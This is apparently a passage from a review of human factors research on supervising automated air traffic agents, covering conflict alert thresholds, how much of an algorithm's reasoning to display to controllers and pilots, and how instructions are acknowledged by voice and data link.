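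The pilots came too close to other traffic in 18 of the 132 trials (13.6%), and the display made no significant difference. Bartik and colleagues conclude that pilots do not need the extra detail to perform adequately. That is fair for the encounters they used, which involved one or two other aircraft. But with so few failures to compare, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

### When to sound the alert

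Waiting to issue an alert makes it more reliable, because an early prediction can still change, but it leaves less time to respond. In the worked case, a speed error of 3% would make an alert issued now false. If the system issued the alert two minutes before the closest point, the error would have to be 7%.

Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, explain the choice of alert threshold with signal detection theory, which describes how people or machines pick out a signal from noise. A detector with a low threshold catches more real conflicts but raises more false alarms, and a high threshold does the reverse. Reducing both missed conflicts and false alarms requires better information.

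False alarms usually outnumber real ones even when the detector is good, because real conflicts are rare. Suppose a system examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 would lose separation if nobody acted. It detects 99% of the real conflicts and raises a false alarm for 0.5% of the other pairs. Controllers would get about 10 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so 83% of their alerts would be false.

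Measured rates are in this region, but they depend heavily on what the researchers counted. Allendoerfer and colleagues examined 607 conflict alerts from American facilities, along with the controllers' radio calls. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the en-route alerts and 44% of those nearer airports, and none of these cases ended in an operational error. When controllers did respond, 67% of their responses came before the alert. The researchers estimated that 81 to 87% of the alerts were nuisance alerts, which were valid under the system's rules but gave the controller no useful information.

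Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, put the false alert rate at 47%, based on radar tracks for 497 alerts. The two figures are compatible because an alert about a real conflict is still a nuisance to a controller who is already turning one of the aircraft. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports a much higher rate for a system in West African upper airspace. Experts reviewed the 315 alerts it produced in 11 months and judged 313 of them false.

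*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007) distinguishes two effects of unreliable alerts. Frequent false alarms make people slower or less willing to act when the alert sounds, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Frequent misses make them less willing to rely on the absence of an alert. Wickens and colleagues looked for the cry-wolf effect in controllers and did not find it. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones. The comparison covered only five facilities, but the result fits the finding that controllers often act before the alert.

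This result may not apply to someone who supervises an agent. The controllers in these studies were directing the traffic themselves, so they mostly knew about a conflict before the alert, whereas a supervisor may first learn of it from the alert. Even with working controllers, alerts sometimes failed. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite 11 American accident investigations between 2002 and 2006 in which investigators concluded that controllers had not noticed an alert or had not responded to it properly.

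Whether an alert counts as false also depends on its purpose. *Performance and safety Aspects of Short-term Conflict Alert* (Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud, 2010) distinguishes three strategies among air traffic control providers. A conservative provider wants an alert for any loss of separation and accepts many unnecessary ones. A liberal provider wants alerts only for major losses, mainly to prevent collisions. An intermediate provider wants alerts for significant losses, even if they are not major. A conservative provider would consider an alert about the 4.2-mile pass genuine, while a liberal one could consider it a nuisance and would not count the absence of an alert as a miss. Readers therefore need to know a provider's strategy to interpret its false alarm rate.

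Better information can come from the aircraft. SESAR JU's *Enhanced short-term conflict alert (STCA) with down-linked parameters* (2013) describes a European system that receives the level selected in the cockpit and data on whether the aircraft is turning. If a climbing aircraft's crew has selected 32,000 feet and another aircraft is cruising at 33,000, an alert based only on projecting the climb will sound, while one that uses the selected level can stay silent. Using the selected level reduces protection if the aircraft fails to level off, so the designers have to decide how far to rely on it.

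When a system looks only seconds ahead, one more second can greatly reduce its chance of missing a conflict. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) calculates the chance that a system fails to detect a conflict before the aircraft are too close. If p(t) is the chance of detecting the conflict from the message received at time t, the chance of missing it is the product of 1 − p(t) over all messages received before then. This comes to 0.319% with a look-ahead of 5 seconds, 0.089% with 6 and 0.025% with 7. The formula assumes that each message gives an independent chance of detection. If a position error persists from one message to the next, several detections can fail together and the true figure will be higher.

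The available manoeuvres also affect the timing. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) compared onboard collision avoidance systems that order turns, climbs and descents, or changes of speed. Using speed changes alone gave a risk ratio (the collision risk with the system divided by the risk without it) 6 to 69 times higher than the alternatives, and three to four times as many alerts. Adding speed changes to turns or climbs reduced the risk slightly but produced many more alerts. Speed changes may perform badly because they take time to separate aircraft. In the worked case, a 5% change of speed widens the gap by 1.3 miles in 4.6 minutes but by only about half a mile in two minutes, so a system that relies on speed has to act early, when its predictions are weaker.

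A system can have more than one threshold. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended making alerts more conspicuous as the danger grows. They also recommended letting users silence an alert, which would return if the situation worsened. Bartik and colleagues' displays showed another aircraft in yellow if it was due to pass within 0.66 nautical miles and 450 feet in less than 110 seconds, and in red if it was due to pass within 0.08 miles and 100 feet in less than 40 seconds.

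The software also took control of the drone if the pilot had not resolved the conflict. In half the trials it intervened to protect the wider distance, and in the other half only to prevent a near-collision. The earlier intervention did not reduce the number of violations, but they were significantly shorter. Nevertheless, 12 pilots preferred the later intervention and 8 the earlier one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

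### What controllers and drone experts want to see

Zou and Borst asked people who might supervise drone traffic which information they would find useful. Twelve licensed air traffic controllers and twelve drone experts, mainly engineers and pilots, volunteered from Europe and China. The questionnaire involved no live or simulated traffic, so their ratings reflect what they expected to find useful.

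The questionnaire listed 20 display elements from the researchers' taxonomy, such as the predicted minimum separation, the wind and the routes that the planner had explored. Participants rated each from "not at all useful" (0) to "extremely useful" (4) in three scenarios. In the simple scenario, the hospital drone had to avoid a landing aircraft. In the complex one, several drones on different missions had to cross the approach to the runway. In the failure scenario, the planner could not find a route. Participants first rated written descriptions and then, for the simple and complex scenarios only, drawings of the displays.

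Both groups found operational information more useful than engineering information, and the effect sizes were very large: 0.897 for controllers and 0.909 for drone experts, on a scale where the researchers count anything from 0.5 as large. To see what such a figure means, take each controller's average rating for the two kinds of information and rank the twelve controllers by the size of the gap, from 1 to 12. The ranks add up to 78. Controllers who preferred operational information held 74 of these points and the others held 4, so the effect size is

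(74 − 4)/78 ≈ 0.897.

The score shows that nearly everyone rated the same kind of information higher, but not by how much. It would be a perfect 1 even if everybody rated operational information only a tenth of a point higher. The averages also understate the contrast in one respect, because Zou and Borst included domain constraints, such as the drone's range, in both.

Participants gave similar reasons for the preference. One controller wanted to know why the system gave a route and what the route's disadvantages were, but did not think "how it finds this route is useful". A drone expert wanted objective measures for checking a proposal and feared that the inner workings would be too much information. More than a quarter of the controllers would never display the algorithm's workings, while drone experts preferred to be able to call them up.

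Participants cared less about the wind than about any other constraint. Zou and Borst suggest that showing the wind's effect on the drone would be more useful, for instance by marking areas where the wind is too strong to fly. Participants also cared less about what would have happened on the old route than about the new one.

Drone experts liked to see the predicted probability of a loss of separation, which Zou and Borst interpret as a sign of how confident the system is and whether somebody should intervene. Controllers were unconvinced. One wrote that "ATC does not control considering probability". Another said that probability may not represent the danger very well, and that the priority on seeing too little separation would be to increase it, not to compare probabilities. Controllers cared more about where the loss would occur and how close the aircraft would come to each other.

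The controllers' argument is stronger where a person chooses the clearance, because controllers act on any predicted loss of separation and knowing its probability would seldom change what they do. But a probability could help a drone supervisor with forty flights on the screen decide which needs attention first. Zou and Borst think the planner should keep the probability close to zero in most cases and display the reason when it cannot, such as a change in the wind.

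Statistical tests found no significant difference between the overall ratings of controllers and drone experts. In their first report of the survey, *Investigating Transparency Needs for Supervising Unmanned Air Traffic Management Systems*, Zou and Borst took this to mean that one design might suit everybody. But each group had only twelve people, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference, and the later ratings of the drawings hint at one. After seeing the drawings, controllers found the information more useful in complex traffic than they had expected, whereas drone experts found it less useful.

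Participants wanted less engineering detail in the complex scenario, because they feared being overwhelmed, and more when the planner failed. One said everything that helped explain the failure would be useful, and others mentioned the drone's range and the boundaries of its permitted area. The ratings only partly support this pattern. Controllers rated engineering information significantly higher after a failure than in complex traffic, but the survey did not establish a difference between the failure and the simple scenario. The drone experts' ratings of the written descriptions did not differ significantly between scenarios.

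Scenario and type of information had a moderate overall effect on the controllers' ratings (0.383 on a scale from 0 to 1). The failure scenario had no drawings, so nobody has yet rated a picture of a failed search or used one while a drone was waiting for a route.

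## Whether showing the reasoning improves controllers' decisions

Questionnaires can show what people want from a display, but not how they would use it. To study how people use displays, researchers have had controllers and pilots work with automated advice in simulators, varying how much the display showed about the advice. Most of these experiments measured how often people accepted the advice or how well they said they understood it. Although supervisors are there to reject bad advice, few of the experiments measured whether people did so.

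### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

In the European research project MUFASA, sixteen controllers first resolved conflicts by hand in a simulator. They later saw the same conflicts in disguise, with advice presented as automated. Some of this advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution. Controllers accepted these replays more often than other advice, agreed with them more and responded to them faster, but still rejected them 25% of the time.

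Controllers who rejected automated advice might have been prejudiced against machines, they might have changed their minds about the best solution, or the display might not have shown them why the advice made sense. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested each explanation on fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015). The controllers first worked by hand through a set of short scenarios, in which one conflict, between two aircraft crossing at right angles, appeared four times. Two weeks later they received advice on that conflict, which matched either their own usual solution or a colleague's different but acceptable one.

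To test for prejudice, the researchers told the five experienced controllers in one session that the advice came from an air traffic controller, and in another that it came from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals, so the acceptance rate could hardly differ between sessions. In questionnaires, they rated the solutions attributed to a human as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. Two respondents also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so the 95% acceptance rate is weak evidence of approval.

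The nine trainees tested two versions of the solution space diagram, one showing the safe headings at the aircraft's current speed and the other showing them for all speeds at once. They accepted 26 of 36 proposals, with no difference between the versions, but reported that the fuller diagram made it easier to understand why the system had suggested a solution. Both versions showed where the aircraft could safely go but, as Westin and colleagues point out, not why the system preferred one solution to another.

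The remaining possibility is that controllers changed their minds. Ten of the fourteen solved the repeated conflict the same way all four times, but only if the researchers could define "the same way" differently for each controller. When the measure was whether the turned aircraft passed behind or in front of the other, seven controllers chose behind at least three times out of four, four chose in front at least three times, and three chose each twice.

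A little inconsistency can produce many mismatches. Suppose a controller uses a favourite solution with probability p and a single alternative the rest of the time. The chance that a replay of one past solution matches today's choice is

p² + (1 − p)².

For p = 0.85 this is about 0.75, so a controller who departs from habit one time in seven would disagree with about a quarter of the replays. But controllers do not reject every proposal that differs from their own choice. The trainees accepted 12 of the 18 proposals based on a colleague's solution, so inconsistency is probably only part of the explanation.

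The researchers had told all the participants that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not always in the best way. Since there were no errors to catch, rejecting the advice expressed a preference for a different solution.

### Personal advice and fuller displays

MUFASA's successor, MAHALO, varied strategic conformance and transparency separately in simulations in Italy and Sweden. Published counts of its participants differ. In the main report of the results, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues give 34 controllers. They dropped two because of erroneous data and analysed the other 32, 18 from Italy and 14 from Sweden. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), a set of guidelines from the same project, gives 35 in the abstract and 36 in the text, without explaining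 either number. The discrepancy does not affect the findings, because the statistics come from the 32 controllers analysed.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an agent that did the routine work and proposed a new heading whenever it detected a conflict. The proposal was based on the controller's own habits, the average habits of the group, or an optimised solution based on neither. The team had hoped to train a separate machine learning model on each controller, but 36 solutions were too few, so they based the personalised advice on patterns they found in each controller's solutions.

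The simplest display showed a line for the proposed heading. The second added a solution space diagram, and the third also added a written explanation stating the system's target separation. With three kinds of advice, three displays and two conflicts, each controller completed 18 runs. They could accept the proposed heading, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advice outright and move the other aircraft. The simulation then paused while the controllers rated their agreement with the advice and their understanding of it.

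The display had no significant overall effect on any measure, and where there was a trend, responses were slightly worse with more detail. Understanding had little room to improve. In one of the Swedish conflicts, the middle half of the ratings for personal advice lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale, even with the plainest display. The conflicts involved only two aircraft at the same level, and an experienced controller hardly needs a written explanation to see why one of them should turn.

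Controllers did not consistently prefer advice based on their own habits either. In one Italian conflict they preferred the optimised solution to the personal one, while in one of the Swedish conflicts they liked the optimised solution least. The separation distance may explain the difference, because the optimised advice aimed for 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden, where controllers often reduced it.

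Westin and colleagues therefore split the controllers by how close their own usual separation was to the optimised one. In the second Italian conflict, with the fullest display, the closer half typically left the separation as advised, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. The fullest display stated the target separation, so controllers could compare it with their own preference and act on the difference. With the plainer displays, the two halves differed in the same direction but not significantly, so the text may only have strengthened an existing tendency.

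The researchers made this split after seeing the data, and it allowed 84 comparisons (seven measures, three displays and four conflicts). About four of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and the paper lists 11. The general pattern is probably real, but I would not rely on any single result.

Cocchioni and colleagues go further and conclude from the project that controllers do not need transparency as long as the system is doing the right thing. This is true, but it doesn't help a supervisor, who has to find out whether the system is right. More practically, Cocchioni and colleagues advise explaining a proposal when it differs from what the controller would have done, and letting controllers decide what they see and when. They think that in an urgent conflict, showing the resulting separation would be enough.

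### A bare solution against a picture of the search

MAHALO's diagram showed controllers the traffic and its limits, while ARTIMATION also showed them what its algorithm had tried. Its genetic algorithm, described by Hurter, Degas and colleagues in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, starts with many candidate sets of trajectories, keeps mostly the best ones, and repeatedly alters and recombines them. It scored each candidate by how long any conflicts lasted, how far the aircraft flew and how many turns they made.

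The participants were eleven experts, most of them instructors, and ten students close to finishing their training. (The paper's abstract reverses these numbers, but the debriefing results fit the ones given here.) Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic leading up to a conflict, studied the algorithm's solution for up to a minute and then drew the solution they would use.

The bare display showed the new trajectories, the instructions to issue, in order, and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe trajectories and red areas where it had found conflicts, so a controller could see how long each turn could wait. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and the last solution that would still work if the controller delayed.

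| Average rating, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand: easy conflicts | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand: hard conflicts | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system generated it: easy conflicts | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the system generated it: hard conflicts | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

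On average, the explanations made the solutions harder to follow and left people feeling no better informed about the reasons for them. These averages probably do not cover everyone, because they are all multiples of one ninth, which 21 people answering once each could not have produced. In the paper's statistical tests on the full sample, people also understood the bare solution better than the storyboard and found it more acceptable than either alternative.

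All eleven experts and six of the ten students preferred the bare solution. They could decide faster with it, and it did not cover other information on the radar screen. Some experts were reluctant to use any solution they had not devised, because they might be unable to recover quickly if it went wrong. Others noted that the algorithm tended to move few aircraft, whereas they would spread the delay so that no single flight was delayed too much. A map of the search would not settle this disagreement about what good controlling is.

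The comparison was somewhat unfair to the explanations, because the bare solution resembled tools the experts had used for years and they had little practice with the other two. The paper also reports that acceptance correlated with "human performance", but it measured performance in that analysis with questionnaire ratings of things like trust, usability and expected benefit. The correlation therefore shows that people who liked the tool also tended to expect it to help them.

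Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out when a controller has to decide quickly, and using them in training, in development and after unexpected behaviour. Two controllers worried about using them in training, because students who meet the tool too early might copy its methods before developing their own. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) later asked, in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, whether controllers need explanations for such advice at all, given that earlier explanations had done no better than a black box.

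The TAPAS researchers based their case for operational information, which their system showed as tables of expected outcomes, on trust. Controllers may come to trust a table because its figures have been right, and keep trusting it when they are wrong. Whether they would notice the errors is a separate question, which requires measuring what controllers check.

### Pilots who checked less

In the NASA study *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues recorded what twelve airline pilots checked while playing a ground-based dispatcher who had to divert six aircraft at a time, under time pressure. For each aircraft, an automated planner considered every runway within 200 nautical miles, estimated the risks from weather, terrain, runway length and other factors, and recommended one runway.

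The baseline display showed pilots the recommended runway and some basic facts about it. The second display added the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 55%, and the third also gave written reasons for that figure. With all three, pilots could look up the weather reports and approach charts the planner had used, or ask it about other airports. In every scenario, three aircraft had a good option, with an 80 to 100% chance of landing at the first attempt, and the best chance for the other three was between 40 and 65%.

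Pilots trusted the planner more when it showed more, and they checked it less. They looked up the weather or the charts for 62 to 65% of recommendations with the baseline display, and for only 28 to 44% with the other two. How often they looked for an alternative airport depended on the risk:

| Display | Looked for alternatives, low-risk aircraft | Looked for alternatives, high-risk aircraft |
|---|---|---|
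| Recommendation only | 74% | 73% |
| With the chance of landing | 38% | 76% |
| With the chance of landing and written reasons | 37% | 78% |

When pilots saw only the recommendation, they searched equally often whether or not the aircraft was in trouble, even though they could have found out which was the case in a few clicks. When they saw the probability, they could concentrate their searches on the aircraft in trouble. This is the clearest benefit of transparency in any of these experiments. The written reasons made no measurable difference to what the pilots checked.

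The benefit of displaying the probability depends on the probability being right. Suppose the planner labels a bad recommendation as low-risk, and any pilot who looks for alternatives discovers the mistake. Then 26% of pilots would miss it with the baseline display, and 62% would miss it with the probability on the screen. The experiment could not show whether this happens, because the planner always recommended the option that its own risk calculation ranked best.

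According to the abstract, pilots agreed with the planner more often when it was more transparent. Agreement ranged from 73 to 95%, but the effect of transparency was not statistically significant. With twelve pilots who mostly agreed with the planner anyway, the study could not have established whether transparency affects agreement.

### Advice that could be wrong

In Project Bluebird's sessions, published in November 2026, the automation made mistakes of its own. Procter and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two automated agents, Hawk and Falcon, work a simulated sector. The screen marked the relevant aircraft, kept a running list of recent clearances in the corner and showed Falcon's plans. The marking let the controllers diagnose one of Hawk's errors as needless caution about an aircraft that was catching up with another at 12 knots. In another case, Hawk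 kept giving headings to a flight that could have returned to its own route. The controllers recognised this as over-controlling because they knew what a competent colleague would have done, but they could not tell why Hawk was doing it.

They found Falcon's full plans harder to read, partly because of how Falcon works. It starts with the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector, finds the aircraft that would get in its way, then the aircraft that would get in theirs, and optimises the whole group together. A flight may therefore turn because of another that it will never come near, and a controller who looks only at one pair of aircraft will find no reason for the turn.

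These sessions show that a simple marking can help controllers diagnose an agent's faults, but not how much it helps. The paper does not report a comparison with an unmarked screen, how many mistakes controllers overlooked, or how many controllers took part.

*Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC* reports an experiment that deliberately included incorrect advice. Sixteen people monitored automation that carried out its own advice unless they vetoed it. All received the same sequence of correct and incorrect advice. For eight of them, the solution space diagram also explicitly linked the limits it showed to their causes. In complex traffic, these links significantly improved fault detection and diagnosis.

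This is better evidence for transparency than any acceptance rate, although the groups were small and the participants' average age of 27 suggests that few were veteran controllers. The added information was also limited to helping people check the advice against the traffic, and did not describe how the algorithm had searched.

The most relevant recent studies in which the advice was sometimes wrong come from outside air traffic control. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used a simplified ship collision avoidance task with an imperfect decision aid. When participants were told before the task which features of the situation the aid took into account, they followed it more and performed better. They may not have become better at spotting its errors, because following an aid that is usually right improves the average result. Still, the explanation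 took up no time during the task.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a general study of AI advice from November 2026, separated the two effects. With written explanations, participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without them, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports. When the advice was wrong, they corrected it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be chance. If everyone who failed to correct wrong advice counts as having accepted it, the gap between accepting good and bad advice was

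69.9 − 60.0 = 9.9 percentage points without explanations
74.6 − 62.3 = 12.3 percentage points with them.

The paper found no significant evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart. An average acceptance rate would have made the explanations look more useful than they were.

Explanations can also mislead, and the most misleading format may depend on the reader. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion with an explanation and could then switch. Text was the most misleading format for people with no experience of AI. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time. For people who had used AI before, the most misleading format was bar charts, at 59.0%. These percentages should not be applied to controllers judging traffic, because their training gives them an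 independent way to check the advice. But their expertise alone is not a good reason to assume that a numerical display is safe.

Experiments like these are hard to run with controllers, partly because they require so many proposals. Suppose people catch 60% of wrong proposals with one display and 80% with another. Researchers need about 80 wrong proposals per display to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, and more if some controllers are much better than others at catching errors. If one proposal in 20 is wrong, that means 1,600 proposals per display, or 50 for each of 32 controllers. MAHALO's controllers saw six per display. Making half the proposals wrong would shrink the experiment, but participants would soon learn to distrust them all, which is easier than staying alert to a rare mistake.

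### Detailed replay for training, intent for live work

Several of these researchers reached a similar compromise: they would explain the system thoroughly when there is time and keep the live display short. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) turn this into a design with two kinds of display. The design is for Mallard, another Project Bluebird agent, which plans clearances by rule and simulates each plan before using it.

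Mallard is meant for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed, satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to each side. When its simulation predicts a conflict, it assigns the encounter to one of 36 classes, based on the aircraft's vertical movements (four types), relative headings (three) and relative speeds (three). It then works through a ranked list of standard manoeuvres. For two aircraft meeting head-on at the same level, the first choice is to move them into opposite lanes, 7 miles apart. Each should stay within a mile of its lane, so at least 5 miles remain between them. If the simulation shows that this would create a conflict with a third aircraft, Mallard tries to resolve that conflict too, or goes back and tries another manoeuvre, such as a descent.

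The detailed display is for training and review. An instructor can move back and forth along a timeline and see each predicted conflict, how Mallard classified it, which manoeuvre it selected and which part of each aircraft's plan it changed. Another view lists the conditions that trigger each clearance. The replay shows the steps that produced the decision, so it is less likely to give a plausible but false reason than an explanation written afterwards. The instructor could notice, for instance, that Mallard classified an encounter correctly but that its first-choice manoeuvre was poor for that sector.

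The live display would show only where the aircraft are going, where Mallard predicts it will issue its next clearances, which clearances are ready for review, and any conflict alerts with suggested resolutions. Controllers could call up the reasons but would not see them by default.

Much of the evidence supports this division. The ARTIMATION experts wanted to decide quickly, NASA's pilots made no measurable use of written reasons, and respondents to Zou and Borst's survey generally preferred operational information when everything was working. The ship experiment suggests that an explanation given beforehand can change how people use a system later.

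Controllers will ask for the reasons only if they suspect something is wrong. NASA's pilots looked for alternatives half as often when the planner showed a reassuring number, and a smooth line on a radar screen may reassure a controller in the same way. Cocchioni and colleagues suggest that the system could offer an explanation unprompted when it detects disagreement. That would help with unfamiliar advice, but not with a wrong clearance that looks like the one the controller would have given.

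A live display would therefore probably need to show some of the limits that helped people find planted errors, such as the headings that other traffic rules out. These take up more of the screen than a line but less than a history of the search. Replays could also include decisions that Mallard got wrong, so that controllers learn to recognise its typical mistakes from the intended trajectories alone. Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both displays in Bluebird's simulator but have not yet tested either with controllers.

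## Acknowledging an instruction

An operator who tries to change an agent's planned trajectory needs to know whether the change has taken effect. The first sign is usually an acknowledgement, but "acknowledged" can mean that the instruction arrived, that the recipient understood it, that the recipient accepted it, or that the aircraft has begun to carry it out. An instruction can reach one of these stages without reaching the next.

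An instruction can fail to reach an aircraft when two people transmit on the same frequency at once and block each other. The controller may then expect the aircraft to descend even though its crew never heard the call.

A crew can read back an instruction correctly and still misunderstand it. In January 2024, a coast guard aircraft entered a runway at Tokyo's Haneda airport in front of a landing airliner, and five of the six people aboard the smaller aircraft died in the collision. The controller had told the coast guard crew that they were number one for departure and should taxi to a holding point short of the runway. They read this back correctly but, according to *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), mistook being number one for clearance to enter the runway.

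A crew can also understand an instruction without accepting it. On the radio, "roger" means only that the pilot has received the message, so a controller who clears a heavy aircraft to 37,000 feet and hears "roger" does not know whether the aircraft can climb that high. Even a crew that has accepted the climb may answer a call from the cabin and forget to set the new level, so the aircraft stays where it is.

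### Instructions by voice

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, requires pilots to read back the safety-related parts of a spoken clearance. According to *Read-back or Hear-back*, these include every route clearance and every clearance to enter, land on or take off from a runway.

Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to descend to 24,000 feet and the pilot reads back 22,000. The controller should notice the mistake and repeat the correct level, which the pilot then reads back. If the controller misses the mistake, which is called a hearback error, the first sign of trouble may be the aircraft passing 24,000 feet on the radar screen. At a typical descent rate of 2,600 feet a minute, it would then take 23 seconds to reach the level of another aircraft at 23,000 feet.

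Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control*, analysed ten hours of en-route recordings. Pilots made 9 readback errors in 1,169 clearances and instructions (0.77%), and controllers failed to correct 2 of them. That is one uncorrected error in about 585 instructions, or one every five hours. Eight of the nine errors concerned a radio frequency and one concerned a level. A 1993 study found almost the same error rate, 0.76%, and controllers missed 11% of those errors.

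The rate of readback errors is therefore fairly well established, but the share that controllers miss is not. The Kansas City figure of 22% is based on only nine errors, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 60%.

Neither figure includes mistakes that a readback cannot reveal. The Haneda readback would have counted as correct, and so would the readback of an instruction that the controller got wrong. If a controller means 32,000 feet but says 33,000, the pilot will repeat 33,000, and the controller may hear 32,000 because that is the number they had in mind.

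Pilots do not always read back instructions in full. In Kansas City, they gave a full readback with their full call sign 74% of the time. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that full readbacks in American approach control had risen from 60% in 1996 to more than 82% in 2004. Full readbacks are harder on busy frequencies because pilots have less time to speak and controllers talk faster. The Kansas City frequencies were in use 35% of the time on average and 64% in the busiest hour. Other transmissions wholly or partly blocked nearly 2% of calls.

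One advantage of voice communication is that a missing reply is easy to notice. When controllers told pilots to change frequency, pilots began replying an average of eight seconds after the controller started speaking. In 8% of cases, the pilot did not answer promptly and the controller had to call again. The longest wait for a reply was 8 minutes and 20 seconds.

A pilot may read back an instruction well before the aircraft begins to carry it out. Wüstenbecker, Renkhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis and prediction of pilot response time to air traffic control*, analysed about 830,000 clearances in Swedish airspace. The aircraft began to manoeuvre 20.5 seconds after the clearance on average, whereas earlier research had put the delay before a readback at around 3 seconds. An airliner at 480 knots flies 2.7 nautical miles in 20.5 seconds.

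That average leaves out delays of 90 seconds or more, many of which may have had good reasons that are not in the data. A manoeuvre also counts as begun only when the aircraft has completed 5% of the change. For a climb of 20,000 feet, this means the first 1,000 feet, which take 26 seconds at the average climb rate in the data. The measured delay in long climbs therefore includes some time spent climbing.

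According to *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications*, ICAO's safety assessment panel has historically assumed that a pilot takes 30 seconds to react to a critical instruction. The Swedish average is shorter, but some of the Swedish delays exceed a minute. The delays are also hard to predict. Wüstenbecker and colleagues trained a model on the aircraft's level, speed, vertical rate, size of manoeuvre and time of day, and it explained only 1% of the variation in when level changes began. An agent that issues clearances would have to allow for a slow start and watch for the manoeuvre, because it cannot tell from the readback or a forecast when the manoeuvre will begin.

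### Instructions by data link

AIN's *Eurocontrol Issues CPDLC Datalink Guidelines for Aircraft Operators* (2026) reports that most of Europe's airspace now requires aircraft to carry data link. American en-route centres are further behind. The NAC Joint Analysis Team, which assessed the US programme for the FAA, described it as at an early stage, with full services planned for 2027.

With data link, equipment confirms that a message has arrived before any person answers it. ICAO's *Global Operational Data Link (GOLD) Manual* (2016) describes two networks that differ in what they can confirm. The older one, FANS 1/A, can report that a message has reached the aircraft, but not that the crew can see it. If that report is lost, the controller may think that delivery failed when the message is already on board. The newer one, ATN B1, can return a "logical acknowledgement" once the message is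 available for display.

EASA's *CS ACNS.B.DLS.B1.070 CPDLC uplink messages* (2022), part of the European certification rules, lists the crew's standard replies, including WILCO ("will comply"), UNABLE, STANDBY and ROGER. A crew can add a reason for refusing, such as weather.

| What the controller has received | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Whether the message arrived |
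| Delivery report (FANS 1/A) | The message reached the aircraft | Whether the crew can see it |
| Logical acknowledgement (ATN B1) | The crew can see the message | Whether anyone has read it |
| STANDBY | The crew is considering it | Whether they will accept |
| WILCO | The crew has accepted | Whether they read it correctly and have started |
| UNABLE | The crew has refused | What they can do instead |

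Until the crew answers WILCO or UNABLE, the exchange stays open and the controller has to plan for both answers. If the message clears an aircraft to climb from 32,000 to 36,000 feet, the controller must keep other traffic clear of its present level and every level it may climb through. By voice, the wait is usually a few seconds. By data link, pilots have about a minute to answer, according to advice published by Avi-Go, and STANDBY gives them longer. This is one reason controllers use voice for anything urgent.

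Timers stop an exchange from staying open unnoticed, but an expired timer does not remove the message from the cockpit. A crew that finds the clearance late may still follow it, so the controller has to cancel it explicitly.

Some aircraft also have a monitor that warns of messages that took too long to arrive, and controllers send a message to set the maximum delay. *NAT OPS Bulletin 2018 002* (2018) instructs North Atlantic crews to answer this message with ROGER even if their aircraft has no such monitor, mainly to avoid leaving the exchange open. Crews without the monitor should add TIMER NOT AVAILABLE. A person reading the whole reply will understand that the aircraft has no monitor, but software that looked only for ROGER would wrongly record the aircraft as checking for late messages.

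Data link removes some errors entirely. Lennertz and colleagues point out that accents and fast speech cannot garble a text message, and that a crew cannot accept a message meant for another aircraft if it never reaches them. But the controller can still send the wrong clearance, and the pilot can still misread a message. EUROCONTROL's *Document repository* includes a leaflet about possible misunderstandings of a single standard message.

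WILCO is a weaker check on understanding than a readback. A pilot who reads 35,000 feet as 33,000 sends the same WILCO as one who read it correctly, and the controller has nothing to compare with the original. Some aircraft let the crew load a clearance directly into the flight computer, which at least avoids typing errors.

With data link, pilots also no longer overhear instructions to other aircraft. On a shared voice frequency, a crew about to land may hear the controller clear another aircraft onto the same runway. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Taxi Solution for Airport Operations* (Hakkeling-Mesland, van Beek and colleagues, 2011) lists this loss as a drawback of data link, along with slower responses.

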